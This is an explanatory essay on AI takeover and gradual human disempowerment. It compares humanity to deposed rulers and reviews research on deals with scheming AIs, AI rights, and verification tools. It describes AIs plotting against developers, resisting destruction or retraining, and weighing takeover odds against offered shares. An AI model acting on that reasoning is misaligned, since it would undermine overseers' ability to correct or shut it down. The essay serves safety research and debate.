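### The subjects lose power, not the tyrant

When a brutal ruler falls, most of his subjects usually gain. A promise to protect him denies his victims justice, and their demands for it are one reason such promises fail, as Habré found in Senegal. If AI systems took over, the people losing power would include everyone who had been badly governed. Few of them would have done anything to deserve punishment, so a promise to spare them would not face the moral objection to an amnesty for killers. That would make a promise of safety to humanity easier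 to keep.

But AI systems might have grievances of their own. *Against Coercion* (2026) begins with a thought experiment about an intelligent being that wakes to find its designers will destroy it unless it adopts their values. The author would react with anger, fear and above all mistrust, and asks whether artificial agents would be any different. Expecting the same reaction from AI is a guess based on human psychology, but even an AI without feelings would have reason to resist people who planned to destroy it. Goldstein adds that keeping AIs in something like slavery would give them a strong incentive to rebel.

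The deposed ruler has another advantage, which probably matters more. After he steps down, he lives among millions of people whom the new government needs as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and the laws that protect them can also protect him. If all humans lose power together, they may have no such population to join. Supporting billions of people also takes far more land and energy than keeping one ruler in comfort.

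### Control that passes without a bargain

Humans might also lose control without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI did most of the work, less income would reach people, and governments that taxed AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies and states that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that did not.

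Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic necessities because AI systems can pay more for land, energy and raw materials.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud compared humans with kings when he spoke to Rob Wiblin in August 2025. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but they ended up as figureheads with a small share of the wealth. The English aristocracy owned the land before the Industrial Revolution, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud fears that humans will become a "useless head of state" for a machine economy they do not understand. He thinks there is a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

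Most figurehead monarchs lived safely, which is fairly encouraging on the narrow question of survival. Even where voters abolished the monarchy, as in Italy in 1946 and Greece in 1974, the last kings lived for decades afterwards. But both were abroad at the time or soon after, and the states they had headed still needed human citizens. A deposed humanity would have no other country to go to, and its new rulers would not need human citizens.

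A gradual loss of control avoids the fighting in which Greenblatt expects many people to die, but people may never trade their ability to resist for anything. Life might be comfortable for a long time while the machine economy grew. Duvenaud expects the danger to come later, when a basic resource such as land or power becomes scarce. A few people living on an acre might then look as wasteful as Puyi's court did, when the same energy could run millions of digital minds. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that humans would lose everything, and that they might keep a small income forever because it would cost so little. But he questions whether they could enforce their right to it.

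### Promises that people could check

The strongest point in favour of the AI case is that AI systems are software. Engineers can copy an AI system, test it thousands of times and examine its inner workings, though they understand only part of what they find. An AI that wanted humans to believe its promise of safety might therefore gain by letting them inspect it, or by giving up its ability to break the promise. A deposed ruler's successor has neither option, because nobody can look into his mind to see whether he means to keep his word, or make him unable to break it.

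AI systems could also enforce agreements between rivals. Two states that feared each other could jointly train an AI to hold their weapons and apply agreed rules. Or they could put the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in joint custody, so that neither could alter it alone. Each state would then have less reason to attack before the other grew stronger. Small agreements of this kind might lead to larger ones. In one scenario in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them might dominate.

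These arrangements would protect whoever had power when the parties signed them. If the AIs obeyed a few leaders personally, those leaders could divide the world among themselves and make the division permanent. Fast progress also leaves less time to build the tools, and a leader who expected to lose the race might attack before the tools were ready.

*Agenda* sets out what humans and AIs would need in order to negotiate. Each side would send an AI delegate into a sealed system, where the delegates could reveal secrets to each other. They would publish only the agreement, and the system would then erase the delegates. This would address the information problems that Goldstein describes, although the terms of a deal can reveal something about each side's strength. An AI would also need evidence that the system was not a trap.

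*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines similar tools for a different purpose, helping the United States reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. Few of the tools are ready.

| Tool | What it would do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for AI behaviour | Make a model refuse to help with an attack | In use, but models do not always follow them |
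| Locks on weapons | Prevent unauthorised use | In use on nuclear weapons, but they restrain individuals and not the state |
| Limits built into AI chips | Keep models from gaining certain abilities | Perhaps several years away |
| Escrow | Make a party forfeit assets if it breaks its promise | Familiar in business, untried for this purpose |
| Active shields | Let weapons fire only after an attack | Proposal |
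| Automatic degradation | Disable a party's key systems if it attacks | Proposal |
| Sealed negotiation between AI delegates | Let each side reveal secrets safely | Proposal |

Most of these tools would work worse between humans and a superior AI than between two states. Escrow needs a third party that can keep the assets, and an AI that had taken over could seize them back. Inspectors would have to show both that the AI they examined was safe and that no other copy or secret system existed. Patell and Guest add that a guarantee would have to hold for every later version of the AI, which is harder still. If engineers made a commitment permanent, they also could not correct a mistake in it.

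It may be possible to check an AI's promises, which is a reason for hope, but mainly if people develop the tools for checking before they need them. An AI that had already taken power would have no strategic reason to submit to inspection.

### When humans make the offer

While humans can still shut down AI systems, they are like an opposition that wants a ruler to leave quietly. They could promise AI systems something that gives the systems less reason to resist. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, starts from a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

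One remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while people keep them at work. Salib and Goldstein show that this can succeed if an obedient AI gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. But the AI must get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so there would not be enough for both if a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999 instead of 5,000. AIs would also have little reason to believe the promise, since people would gain by breaking it.

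Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. People might then trade computing time for a cancer cure, for example. A court could enforce many small trades, but it could not enforce an agreement not to destroy the other side, because there might be nobody left to sue. With their numbers, and with each year valued at 0.9 of the one before, peace is worth more than a one-sided attack if trade gives each side more than 200 a year. Mutual attack would still be stable, because a side that held back alone would get nothing, so peace would require each side to expect the other to choose it.

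Property would also give AIs something to lose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called A-corps, through which AIs could hold assets that courts could confiscate. One objection is that A-corps would help a deceptive AI gather resources for a later attack. The paper replies that such an AI would seek resources anyway, by less visible means. Neither rights nor A-corps would restrain an AI that no longer needed anything from people and could ignore the courts, and Salib and Goldstein leave such systems out of their argument.

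A narrower idea is to pay secretly misaligned AIs to admit it and cooperate. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, June 2025) concerns AIs that plot against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. More capable systems will soon replace them, so they have few better options than a deal. Shlegeris says in his summary of the post that AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse one.

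The smallest share an AI should accept depends on its chance of taking everything and on how much it trusts the promise. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of taking everything and gets nothing if it fails. If it fully trusts the promise, it should accept any share above 20 percent. If it thinks the promise has only an even chance of being kept, it needs more than 40 percent. Better security that cut its chance of success to 5 percent would lower that 40 percent to 10. An AI with a 99.9 percent chance of success would refuse even a promise of everything unless it was almost certain that people would keep it.

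Humans face the same commitment problem with an AI as a new government does with a deposed ruler. Once the AI has confessed and its developers have contained it, they save money by not paying what they promised. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that an AI also cannot easily tell a real offer from a test, because people control much of what it sees and remembers.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests using contracts that courts already enforce, an idea credited to the law professor Gabriel Weil. The company would sign an ordinary contract with a person the AI trusted, who would promise to use the payment for the AI's benefit. The AI would have to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and the company would pay later if people could verify that the AI had complied. The AI would not need to trust the company or believe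 that judges would side with a machine against humans. It would still need to trust the person, and the contract would be worthless if the legal system collapsed.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, since these depend less on long-term promises. For example, a company could give an AI an agreed amount of computing time as soon as it revealed a flaw. This might work for an AI with modest wants, but one that wanted a share of the distant future would still have to rely on a promise that humans could break.
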